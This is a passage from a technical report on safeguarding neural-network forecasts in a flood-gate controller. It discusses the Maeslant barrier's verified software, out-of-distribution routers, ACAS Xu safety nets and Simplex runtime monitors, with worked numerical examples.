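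The table counts a step as unsafe when the learned safety estimate was negative, not when the car hit something, so it partly evaluates the system using the system's own estimates. Huriot and colleagues describe their result as a soft guarantee. It limits how often the estimates are too optimistic in the long run, but does not certify that the backup is safe.

Changing a threshold leads the system into situations that differ from those in the records used to set the margin, so the margin may not hold there. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges this problem for similar systems. The gate has the same problem with its own records.

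### Limiting what a forecast may trigger

No margin is certain to hold, so designers can also limit the damage a wrong forecast can do. Some reservoir managers already do this. At reservoirs that both store drinking water and protect against floods, managers conventionally keep a fixed volume empty throughout the wet season and release any water that enters it, even if no storm is forecast. Forecast-informed reservoir operation lets them keep some of that water while the forecast is dry, provided they release it when a storm is forecast. US agencies have tried this at Lake Mendocino in California.

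The forecast controls only a limited band of storage. Suppose a reservoir's calendar allows it to hold 100 million cubic metres in winter. Managers may keep up to 10 million more if the forecast is dry, but above 110 million they must release water whatever the forecast. If the outlets can safely release 5 million a day, emptying the band takes two days, so managers need forecasts that are reliable two or three days ahead and can ignore less reliable, longer-range ones. If the forecast misses a storm, the reservoir has up to 10 million cubic metres less empty space than the calendar would have provided. Engineers can calculate the downstream effects of that shortage in advance.

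This is a stronger safeguard than a 0.30 m limit on a network's correction, because it restricts the amount of water at stake rather than a calculated value.

The gate has less room for such a band. Its forecast is useful only if it can keep the gate open above 2.00 m, the highest level from which the gate is certain to close in time. Designers could still add a rule that closes the gate when the measured level reaches 2.50 m, whatever the forecast. If the water were rising at 0.25 m per hour, it would reach 3.00 m just as the gate finished closing. At the fastest rise, it would reach 3.50 m by then and flood the town, though less badly than if the gate had stayed open. The reservoir's band works better because the managers can empty that band in the time a good forecast gives them.

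### How the Maeslant barrier decides

The Maeslant barrier, whose documented design contains no neural network, shows how far engineers can take conventional logic in a system that acts on forecasts. It closes the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel that connects Rotterdam with the North Sea and carries Rhine water out to sea.

The barrier consists of two hollow steel walls, each 210 m long and 22 m high, which normally rest in docks on the banks. To close it, the control system floods the docks until the walls float, opens the dock doors, pushes the walls into the channel and lets water into them until they sink to the bottom. Three programs share this work. BOS, whose Dutch name means "decision and support system", decides when to close and open. BesW controls the pumps, valves and doors, and BesL drives the machines that push and pull the walls.

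*Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, explains that BOS combines weather forecasts, measured water levels and flood simulations, then applies written decision rules. CGI, which built BOS, says the system recalculates the expected water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht every 10 minutes. The rules divide the time before a forecast flood into phases, including a warning phase, a phase in which the channel is blocked to ships, and the closure itself. If a new forecast no longer shows dangerously high water, BOS can return to rest.

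This gives the barrier some protection against changing forecasts, because the early phases cost less to cancel than a full closure. BOS also messages the harbour control centre before it raises the water in the docks. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, it issues a warning and carries on.

### Allowed failures, and why a computer decides

Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, give the requirements for the software. The probability that it fails to close the barrier when closure is deemed necessary had to be below 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The probability that it fails to open the barrier on request had to be below 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. (Goorden and colleagues, citing other papers on the project, give 10⁻⁵ for both.)

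The limit for opening is stricter because the walls are built to hold back the sea. If the Rhine rises higher on the inside than the sea does on the outside, the pressure can destroy the whole barrier. The city would then be exposed to later storms too, rather than only to the one storm it would face if the barrier failed to close.

These limits also explain why the designers did not leave the decision to people. According to Chaudron and colleagues, a person fails about once in 1,000 times at a complex task such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. That is ten times the limit for closing and a hundred times the limit for opening. The comparison is inexact because 1 in 1,000 is a general figure for human error, while the software's figure was a target. But the designers could try to build software that met the target, and they had no way to make an operator ten times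 as reliable.

### Specifying the software

The builders could not establish such a low failure rate by testing, which CGI estimates would have taken 2,000 years or more. They relied instead on a careful development process, which took three years and about 25 person-years of work and produced some 450,000 lines of code. BOS went into full operation in October 1998.

That process included formal specification, which means stating in mathematical notation what the software must do. The team used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, to describe what each function does to its data, and Promela to describe how processes exchange messages. A program called Spin searched the Promela models for deadlocks, in which processes wait for each other forever, and found significant errors in early designs. The available tool for Z checked little more than syntax and data types, so the team had to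 look by hand for combinations of conditions that a specification had omitted.

Chaudron and colleagues report that writing the formal descriptions exposed more errors than checking them afterwards did. This was useful, but it did not prove the system correct. The team reasoned mathematically only about the design of very small parts of it. Programmers wrote the code by hand from the specifications, and nobody fully proved any of that code.

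The original team also did not formalise the decision rules, as Goorden and colleagues point out. The part of BOS that turns a forecast into a command existed only as ordinary text. When Goorden and colleagues later modelled some of these rules, they found that the text listed steps in order without giving the reasons for the order. For example, they first assumed that the docks could not fill until the harbour had confirmed the message, and experts on the barrier had to correct them. Their software generated control logic from 19 models of components and 95 of requirements. This logic satisfies all the stated requirements by construction, so it would also have implemented a wrong requirement, such as the one about the harbour, if nobody had corrected it.

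Beers and colleagues recount that other researchers later found discrepancies between the code and its Z specification in a component called "Determine Excessive Water Level". That component is part of the step in which BOS checks whether the expected water level is too high, as is the 2.59 m comparison at the invented station.

### The dispute of 2006 and the closure of 2023

The barrier's reliability became a public issue in 2006. The responsible minister wrote to parliament in February. In April, two computer scientists asked in a Dutch trade journal how reliable the barrier was, and in June a group of reviewers delivered a second opinion on its failure probability.

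One reason such a dispute can arise is that the limits of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ apply to the software, while a closure also needs working pumps, doors and power. If the machinery failed in 1 of 100 closures (an invented figure), the barrier would fail in about 1.01% of closures with software at the 10⁻⁴ limit, and in about 1.001% with software at the 10⁻⁵ limit.

Few storms tested the system. In the 2007 storm season, the operators lowered the closing level from 3.00 m to 2.60 m above the Dutch reference level to see the barrier work in real weather. It closed during storms that November and in January 2018.

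The barrier first closed automatically at its regular closing level of 3.00 m on 21 December 2023. The forecast that day was for the water at Rotterdam to reach 3.00 m at around 23:30. The port began to reduce traffic at 16:00, and by about 18:00 the channel was empty of moving ships. People were still discussing whether to close the barrier by hand when the computer started the procedure. The closure began at 20:15 and takes about two hours, so it should have finished more than an hour before the water was forecast to reach 3.00 m. The barrier reopened at 04:45 the next morning.

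The forecast, the decision and the machinery worked together in a real storm, which no one can demonstrate with a model. But even a few dozen such successes would be far too few to confirm a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

### The 2025 model of the motion controller

Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace the barrier's software and wants a complete formal description for the new version. Beers and colleagues provided one for BesW in 2025, using a modelling language called mCRL2. Their model is about 5,000 lines long, a third of the length of the existing design. It has about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible states, each a combination of pump settings, door positions, water levels and other variables. That is too many to test individually, but the mCRL2 tools can analyse large groups of states together.

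The researchers checked 40 properties. One of them, for example, states that the procedure for opening a dock door finishes only if at least two switches indicate that the door is open. Each check took less than 40 minutes on a large server. The results were:

| Result | Properties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held at once | 36 | The door procedure finishes only when two switches agree |
| Held after the researchers corrected the wording | 3 | The dock gates open at low water, but only if the wall's joint is lowered |
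| Did not hold | 1 | The dock pumps stay off when the wall is out of position |

Experts on the barrier had deliberately worded one of the three corrected properties wrongly to test the method, which detected the error. The property that failed came from an older specification and no longer applied. Building the model, rather than checking the properties, revealed the most serious fault, which is that the existing design can switch on more pumps than the electricity supply allows.

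The proofs apply to the model, which is simpler than the barrier. It includes only some water levels and leaves out some combinations of broken pumps and valves. It also replaces groups of sensors with single values and omits the details of communication with BOS. Within those limits, the proofs cover far more situations than testing could, including combinations of rare faults that may never have occurred.

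However, all 40 properties concern what BesW does with the commands and measurements it receives. Suppose the forecast peak at Rotterdam is 2.80 m and the water then rises to 3.20 m. BOS does not order a closure, BesW correctly leaves the walls in their docks, and every property holds while the surge enters the channel. The 1999 requirement has the same gap. It limits failures to close when closure is "deemed necessary", so it does not cover cases where the software leaves the barrier open because the forecast was too low.

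Proving that the logic follows its specification therefore gives no evidence that the forecast is right. At the invented station, the cost-loss rule leaves the gate open at flood chances of up to 2%, 200 times the probability of failing to close that the Dutch designers allowed their software. If the forecast error in storms is twice what the engineers assumed, the rule accepts flood chances of up to 15%, and even code without errors would leave the gate open at those chances.

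## Deciding which inputs the neural network handles

The closing threshold of 2.59 m is based on a typical forecast error of 0.20 m. A neural network's error can be much larger on inputs unlike its training data, known as "out of distribution" inputs. Designers can therefore keep a second forecaster, such as a written rule that adds a fixed allowance for wind and air pressure to the tide table. Every 10 minutes, a router then chooses which forecast the station uses. Designers can set up the router in two opposite ways.

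### Edge cases to the network

One way to divide the inputs is to use the rule for ordinary weather and the network for edge cases, because no rule covers those. Whoever writes the rules has to foresee every combination that matters. The station's rule may have an allowance for a north-westerly gale and another for a full river, but none for a gale that changes direction during a spring tide while the river is high. The rule still returns a forecast by adding up its allowances, although nobody has checked that they can be added. The thousands of simulated storms used to train a network may include dozens with similar combinations.

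This design also leaves most of the station's operation to code that engineers can read.

### Edge cases to the rule

The opposite design uses the network in ordinary weather and the rule in rare conditions, because those are usually rare in the training data as well. Nothing in the network limits its error in such conditions, as the negative outflow at the Daecheong reservoir showed. A simple rule may be mediocre in all weather, but engineers can work out in advance what it will do with an unusual input. For instance, a rule that adds an allowance to the tide can never give a value above the highest tide plus the largest allowance.

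Each argument can be right for some systems. The choice depends on how large each part's errors are on the same rare inputs and whether the router can recognise those inputs.

### A worked comparison

As an invented example, suppose the network's forecasts are off by 0.10 m on average for familiar inputs and 0.60 m for unfamiliar ones, while the rule's forecasts are off by 0.25 m on average for both. Unfamiliar inputs make up 5% of the total. A detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones.

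If the router sends flagged inputs to the rule, the average errors are:

unfamiliar inputs: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.32 m

familiar inputs: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.115 m

all inputs: 0.05 × 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.115 = 0.125 m

The table compares this with the alternatives. The last two columns show what happens if the rule's error on unfamiliar inputs is 0.90 m instead of 0.25 m.

| Arrangement | Unfamiliar inputs | All inputs | Unfamiliar inputs, worse rule | All inputs, worse rule |
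|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.60 m | 0.125 m | 0.60 m | 0.125 m |
| Rule alone | 0.25 m | 0.250 m | 0.90 m | 0.283 m |
| Flagged inputs to the rule | 0.32 m | 0.125 m | 0.84 m | 0.151 m |
| Flagged inputs to the network | 0.53 m | 0.250 m | 0.66 m | 0.256 m |

Sending flagged inputs to the original rule nearly halves the error on unfamiliar inputs but leaves the average error over all inputs unchanged. False alarms cancel the gain, because each one replaces a good network forecast with a mediocre one. The router can still be useful, even though the average doesn't show it. If the unfamiliar inputs are mostly storms, reducing the error by 0.28 m there matters far more than increasing it by 0.015 m in ordinary weather.

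With the worse rule, it is better to send flagged inputs to the network instead. The error on unfamiliar inputs is then 0.66 m, compared with 0.84 m when flagged inputs go to the rule. But the network alone does better than either arrangement, so the station would be better off without a router. Sending flagged inputs to the network helps only if the rule has some advantage in ordinary weather. Suppose the rule is off by 0.05 m on familiar inputs, which is plausible for calm tides, and by 0.90 m on the rest. The average error is then 0.085 m with flagged inputs going to the network, 0.093 m for the rule alone and 0.125 m for the network alone. Designers might also accept a less accurate rule in ordinary weather because they can verify it.

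Errors on unfamiliar inputs are the hardest numbers to obtain. Engineers can estimate these errors by leaving whole groups of storms out of training, such as all those from the south-east, and then testing both forecasters on the omitted storms.

### What a router can measure

The simplest router checks each input against a fixed range. It might use the network only if the wind, the pressure and the water level are all within their ranges in the training data. This check would have caught the low starting level at Daecheong. Engineers can read it and test it completely, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Strong wind usually comes with low pressure, so strong wind with high pressure may be missing from the training data even though both values are common.

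A router based on distance can catch that combination. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, taking into account which values usually occur together. For two inputs that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of r, the formula is:

distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

Suppose the correlation between wind and pressure is −0.8. If wind is 2 standard deviations above average and pressure is 2 below, the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1. If both are 2 above, it is 6.3. A limit of 4 would accept the first input and flag the second.

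The distance measure becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. Six hours of wind, pressure and level readings at 10-minute intervals make 108 numbers. If they were independent, the squared distance in ordinary weather would average 108 and typically vary by about 15. One reading that is 3 standard deviations out adds only about 8, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The distance also doesn't show whether the unusual feature matters to the forecast.

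Routers can instead compare several networks trained separately on the same records and flag inputs on which their forecasts differ widely. Like the error estimates in Bayesian KalmanNet, this check fails when all the networks make the same wrong forecast.

A related method relies on a single network's estimate of its own uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this is a mistake in principle, at least for networks that sort inputs into categories. The uncertainty may be high for a familiar input whose outcome is open, and low for an input unlike anything in the network's training data. The storms that peak at either 2.60 m or 3.40 m are an example of the first case. They may be common in the records, yet a network that estimates its uncertainty correctly will be very uncertain about them. A router that sent them to the rule because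 of this uncertainty would discard a good estimate of the flood risk.

Finally, engineers can train another network to predict which forecaster will be closer to the truth. The literature calls this a learned gate, but this report calls it a learned router to avoid confusion with the flood barrier's own gates. The router can learn that the rule is better in one kind of storm and the network in another. To train it, engineers need past storms for which they know both forecasters' errors. The forecasting network must not have trained on those storms, or its errors will look too small. Like any other network, the router can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, so engineers still have to decide when to trust it.

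### How often detectors fail

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs followed bell curves of equal width, the hypothetical detector above would have an AUROC of about 0.93.

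*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) disturbed controllers trained by trial and error and found that no single detector was best at catching every kind of disturbance. A detector based on features of the time series did best on three simple disturbances of the measurements. One that estimates how common a state is did best on stuck actuators and sudden changes of regime. One that predicts the next state from the current state and action did best on delayed measurements and gradual drift. The paper concludes that a designer who picks a single detector for its good results on one family of faults has to accept poor sensitivity to another.

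Another detector, Lyapunov divergence, had a high AUROC at first, but mainly because of when in a run the disturbances occurred. When the comparison used normal and disturbed states from the same point in time, its average AUROC was only 0.539. Under the same bell-curve assumption, such a detector would catch about 13% of unfamiliar inputs while wrongly flagging 10% of familiar ones. In the worked comparison, it would reduce the error on unfamiliar inputs only from the network's 0.60 m to about 0.55 m, and the average error over all inputs would rise from 0.125 m without a detector to 0.137 m.

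Engineers could combine several detectors and flag an input whenever any of them does, but this would also raise more false alarms. Three independent detectors that each flag 10% of familiar inputs would together flag about 27% of them.

Results on images look better. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, for networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, AUROC stays high across detectors and several types of unfamiliar image. But the scores for the different types overlap heavily, so a high score shows that something is unusual but not what. This would be a serious limitation at the gate, where the right response depends on the cause. The rule may help if the storm is unusual, but if the gauge is stuck, the rule receives the same false level as the network, and the station needs a second gauge.

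AUROC also summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, whereas a router uses only one. *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from the Toulouse research institute ANITI, recommends evaluating a detector at the threshold engineers have selected. The proportion of flags that are false alarms also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In the worked comparison, the detector flags 13.5% of inputs, and 70% of the flagged inputs are familiar. If only 1 input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms.

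ANITI raises the more basic objection that a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and make mistakes on familiar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would therefore discard some good forecasts and miss some errors. In its slides, ANITI recommends judging a detector by whether it finds the network's errors, and reports that the best detector of unfamiliar inputs is not always the best at finding errors.

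### ACAS Xu and its tables

Aviation researchers have built a router that looks for errors directly. It was designed for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, which gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory depends on seven quantities, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advisory. Engineers computed a score for each advisory in advance across a large grid of situations and stored the scores in tables. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and selects the advisory with the best score.

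The full table of advisories for aircraft collision avoidance takes up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce a version of the table that had been thinned out by a factor of 180 but still took up more than 2 GB. The network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.07% of situations, but it led to about 18% fewer near mid-air collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely they were. It also produced slightly fewer alerts and reversals. The researchers think the network's smooth output may explain these results, because the table's advice changes abruptly from one grid point to the next.

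A network that performs well on average can still fail dangerously in some situations. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop and found it unsafe even under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared the lookup tables with 5 of the 45 small networks most often used in research. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of situations where its advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it called for a turn.

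Some of that mismatch may come from the tables. Boniol and colleagues used tables that cover about 450 million situations, compared with 120 million in the earlier study, so the networks may have learned from a different version. But the gap between the two kinds of situation is still large enough to matter. Most situations need no action, so the overall score mainly reflects performance on those.

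### The ACAS Xu hybrid

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the networks together with the parts of the table that they get wrong. The design, which later work calls a safety net, has an offline stage and an online one:

1. Train the networks on the whole table. Overfitting, normally a fault, is welcome here because the aim is to memorise the table.
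2. Divide the possible inputs into small boxes whose edges are the table's grid values.
3. For each box, use verification software to work out which advisories the networks could return anywhere inside it.
4. If they could return an advisory that the table does not give for that box, or if the software cannot rule this out, store the table's entries for the box.
5. In flight, check whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table entry, and otherwise use the network.

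The router in step 5 is therefore a list of known exceptions compiled before the first flight, so it does not have to estimate how unusual an input is.

The offline analysis takes a lot of computing. With both aircraft's speeds fixed and no vertical separation, there are 304,000 boxes, of which 84% to 94% passed the check, depending on the network. With variable speeds, there are about 36.8 million. According to ANITI, about 93% of those passed, after 3 days of computing for one type of network and 29 days for another. The remaining boxes, roughly 2.5 million, have to be stored. If each needs a lower and an upper limit for five inputs, at 4 bytes per number, the limits take up about 100 MB, many times the size of a 2.4 MB network.

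Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built complete hybrids for two simplified, open-source relatives of the system, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). They compared the networks with the table at every grid point instead of analysing boxes, and stored each point where network and table differed.

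| Simplified system | Grid points the networks get right | Networks | Stored exceptions | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Every grid point was in the training data, so all the errors occurred on familiar inputs, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs is not designed to flag.

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that the real system's tables need, and with the 512 MB of memory in a recent flight computer. This comparison makes the hybrid look better than it should, because the simplified systems have far smaller tables, with about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points. A plain list of the correct advisory for every point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. That is less than the hybrid needs in both cases, and the list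 would need no network. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB, less than the 35 MiB list. They warn that their totals do not predict the size of a full system, whose tables would have many more points.

The tables' advisories can also be compressed exactly without a network. Boniol and colleagues converted each of the five full 944 MB tables into a binary decision diagram, which represents the advisories as a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and merges all branches that lead to the same answers. The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and give the table's advisory at every grid point. By the same paper's count, networks with a safety net need at least 65 MB per table, even with one input fixed. The diagrams weaken the case for using any network when there is a single intruder, but they store only the best advisory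 and not the scores, so they cannot handle encounters with several aircraft at once.

### Why the method needs a trusted reference

The safety net works because the table defines the correct answer for every input in the grid, so engineers can find all the network's errors in advance. The flood gate has no equivalent table of the true peak for every possible combination of wind, pressure and water level. Past storms cover only a tiny part of those combinations, and a complete table would make the forecaster unnecessary.

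The method could suit a network that copies something engineers can calculate in advance, such as the optimiser in model predictive control. They could run the original on a grid of situations and store its command wherever the network gets it wrong. A physical surge model could also serve as the reference, though the hybrid would reproduce the model's mistakes. The grid also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 values for each of six inputs, it has 64 million points.

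Even an official reference can have faults. Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had written for the networks, and four of them failed in at least one table. Some of these properties had held for the networks tested earlier. Boniol and colleagues therefore ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the correct description of the system. The experiment by Julian and colleagues raises the same doubt, because the network had a lower collision rate than the table. A safety net would have overruled the network wherever the two differed, including where the network did better.

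The guarantee also doesn't cover situations between grid points. In the version by Christensen and colleagues, the software rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point before it looks for an exception, and this rounding can make the advice wrong. The box method avoids this problem by checking every point inside a box, but it requires much more computing.

### Rapid switching between two forecasters

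In the ACAS Xu hybrid, switching between the network and the stored entries should cause few problems, because both reproduce the same table. The previous advisory is also an input, and the simplified systems exclude some sequences, such as a climb immediately after a strong descent.

The two forecasters at the flood gate have no such common source. Suppose the network predicts a peak of 2.40 m and the rule predicts 2.70 m, and neither forecast changes for an hour. If the detector's score hovers around its limit, the router may switch between them every 10 minutes. The gate would start closing on the rule's forecast, which is above the closing threshold of 2.59 m, and reopen on the network's, which is below the reopening threshold of 2.42 m. Having separate thresholds does not prevent this, because the forecasts differ by more than the thresholds do. The three-hour hold would delay reopening,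 but the decision when it ends would still depend on which forecaster was in use.

Switching earlier in the loop can be worse. If a router alternates between two noise filters whose estimates differ by 0.20 m, the filtered level jumps by that amount within 10 minutes. In the forecaster's input, this jump would indicate water rising at 1.2 m per hour, more than twice the fastest real rise.

One remedy is to give the router two limits as well. It might switch to the rule when the Mahalanobis distance exceeds 4 and return to the network only when the distance falls below 3. Designers can also set a minimum time, say an hour, before the router may return to the network. The switch to the rule should have no such delay, because a network that has begun to fail should not stay in use for another hour. If the network handles the edge cases instead, the network and the rule swap roles. Either way,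 whichever is on standby must keep receiving readings, because a recurrent network that starts with an empty memory in the middle of a storm will need time to catch up.

Another remedy is to blend the forecasts and shift the weight from one to the other gradually:

forecast = w × network forecast + (1 − w) × rule forecast

If w can change by at most 0.2 per cycle, a complete change takes five cycles, or 50 minutes. That delay is acceptable when returning to the network after a storm but dangerous when switching away from it. Suppose the network wrongly predicts 1.00 m and the rule correctly predicts 3.20 m. After the first step, w is 0.8 and the blended forecast is 1.44 m. The forecast first exceeds the closing threshold at the fourth step, 30 minutes later, when it reaches 2.76 m. With water at 1.50 m and rising at its fastest, those 30 minutes would use half of the available hour.

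The station could also avoid switching by always acting on the higher of the two forecasts. Its command would then not depend on a detector, and a forecast that is too low would cause harm only if the other was also too low. In the example with 2.40 m and 2.70 m, the gate would close and stay closed. However, the gate would close needlessly more often, because either forecaster could trigger a closure on its own. When the river is high, this policy could also keep the gate shut for too long, so it would need the same exception as the three-hour hold.

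## Safeguards that can override the network

If both forecasts are too low, acting on the higher one does not help. The station therefore needs a safeguard that uses no forecast, can overrule the network, and acts while there is still time to close the gate.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers usually build such a safeguard on the Simplex architecture, an idea pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It originally let them test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software while the equipment was running. Each control cycle has four steps:

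1. A high-performance controller, here the one that contains the network, proposes a command. Nobody has verified this controller.
2. A fallback controller, which is simple and verified, calculates its own command.
3. A runtime monitor checks whether the system would still be in a condition the fallback controller can handle after the proposed command.
4. A switch passes on the proposed command if it would, and the fallback controller's command if it would not.

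Engineers can then focus verification on the fallback controller, the monitor and the switch, and don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the network. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 proposal for systems with much larger networks still uses a Simplex architecture as its runtime layer.

The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Auto GCAS system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

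### The recoverable set

The monitor must intervene before a failure becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore needs a definition of the recoverable set, the conditions from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, calculate how far a small simulated rover must be from an obstacle for its fallback controller, which brakes as hard as it can, to stop it safely. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with deceleration a. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², that is 0.20 m. Phan and colleagues add a 0.20 m safety distance, plus 0.01 m for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the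 rover is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half that speed, 0.26 m is enough.

In general, a recoverable set R must have two properties:

- no condition in R is unsafe;
- if the system is in R and the fallback controller acts, the system is still in R one step later.

These properties give the switching condition, which is that the fallback controller must take over whenever the network's proposed command could take the system out of R by the next step. If the system starts in R and the monitor accepts the command, the system stays in R because the monitor has checked that it will. If the monitor rejects it, the system stays in R because of the second property. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the system never becomes unsafe, however bad the network is.

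This proof requires the monitor to check one step ahead, because a single bad command can take the system too far for the fallback controller to recover it. The monitor can simulate the next step, or engineers can shrink R by the largest change possible in one step. If R is too complicated to calculate in advance, the monitor can simulate the whole recovery in every cycle, although the result is then only as accurate as the simulation. Auto GCAS uses this method when it compares its projected recovery path with a terrain map.

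### A guard on the measured level

At the invented station, the fallback controller only has to start closing the gate. The highest recoverable level with the gate open is therefore the station's worst-case limit, 3.00 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.00 m. A guard on the measured level must start closing the gate at that level, regardless of the forecast. If the network predicts a peak of 2.10 m, the guard still closes the gate, even if the prediction is correct.

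The guard has to allow for its own delays too. If it checks the level only every 10 minutes, the water can rise another 0.08 m before the next check, so the guard has to act at 1.92 m. If it uses a half-hour average to smooth out the waves, the average can lag by 0.13 m, which lowers the threshold to 1.87 m even with continuous checks.

The calculation also depends on assumptions about the sea, the gauge and the gate. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions is wrong and the guard acts at a reading of exactly 2.00 m.

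| Broken assumption | True level when the gate shuts |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 m |
| The gauge reads 0.10 m too low | 3.10 m |
| The water rises at 0.6 m per hour | 3.20 m |
| The gate needs 2.5 hours to close | 3.25 m |
| The gate does not move | whatever level the sea reaches |

The guard works as designed in every row, but it protects the town only in the first. Engineers therefore need evidence for the fastest rise and the closing time, and should add a margin for errors in both.

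The guard is also expensive, because it closes the gate on every tide that reaches 2.00 m, as the station would have to do without a forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 tides a year reach that level, and that without the guard the forecast rule closes the gate 8 times a year and misses one flood in ten years. The forecast rule alone then costs 8 + 0.1 × 50 = 13 units a year, while adding the guard raises the cost to at least 40. At these prices, the guard is worth its cost only if the forecast rule alone would miss more than 32/50 = 0.64 floods a year, or about two every three years.

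If engineers could show that the forecast rule misses only one flood in ten years, the town might reasonably accept some risk and choose a higher threshold, such as the earlier 2.50 m rule. The strict guard is for designers who cannot show this, or for towns where a flood would kill people. If the gate closed in 1 hour instead of 2, the guard's threshold would rise to 2.50 m, which would eliminate many of the needless closures without any improvement to the network.

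### Earlier closures, but no veto

With the guard in place, the network can no longer prevent a closure at 2.00 m, but it can still trigger one earlier. The gate should start closing when either the guard or the forecast rule triggers a closure. If the forecast rule does so at 1.50 m and the water rises at its fastest, the gate finishes closing with the water at 2.50 m instead of 3.00 m. That leaves time to repair a jammed motor and an extra 0.50 m of room for river water behind the gate.

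If the network could veto the guard's command, a forecast that was too low would keep the gate open, which is the failure the guard exists to prevent. A failure of either the forecast or the guard could then be enough to flood the town, whereas without the veto both would have to fail.

Closing the gate early is safe only with respect to the sea. If a faulty network kept predicting a surge, the gate would stay shut while the river rose behind it. The station therefore needs a second guard, on the level behind the gate. Suppose the river can raise that level by 0.2 m per hour and the gate takes 2 hours to open. The second guard must then start opening the gate when the level reaches 3.00 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.60 m, and the network must not be able to block this guard either.

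Opening the gate helps only while the sea is lower than the water behind it, so the second guard has to compare the levels on both sides. It also needs priority over the first guard when the sea is lower. Otherwise the first guard would close the gate again as soon as it opened, because the water would still be above 2.00 m.

### The pendulum and the rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the architecture on two physical systems. They also addressed a risk that the proof above doesn't cover, that the network's software could crash, run late or be compromised by an attacker and disable the monitor too. They used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to run the network on one machine and the monitor and fallback controller on another. Only the second machine could move the motors.

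The first system was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and must be balanced upright. A network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, balanced it. The researchers approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, described by an index that is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the set. The fallback controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. In the reported test, someone pushed the pole, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback controller brought it back.

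The monitor also switched to the fallback controller if the network's output was late. The control cycle lasted 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network took 3.976 ms, which left a margin of only 0.024 ms.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor checked only the current condition, not the next one, partly because the computer had too little time. Their system therefore lacks the step the guarantee depends on. They argue that the true recoverable set is much larger than the ellipsoid, and they found no unrecoverable points on the ellipsoid's edge when they varied the model by 5%. A failure is less likely as a result, but still possible.

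The second system was a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 m long with two bends. The monitor used distances from a lidar, a laser scanner, to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s and one in the middle zone to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person released it. The researchers tested the zones in three ways:

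- They drove the rover towards a wall with a commanded speed close to its maximum of 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it down in time to avoid a collision.
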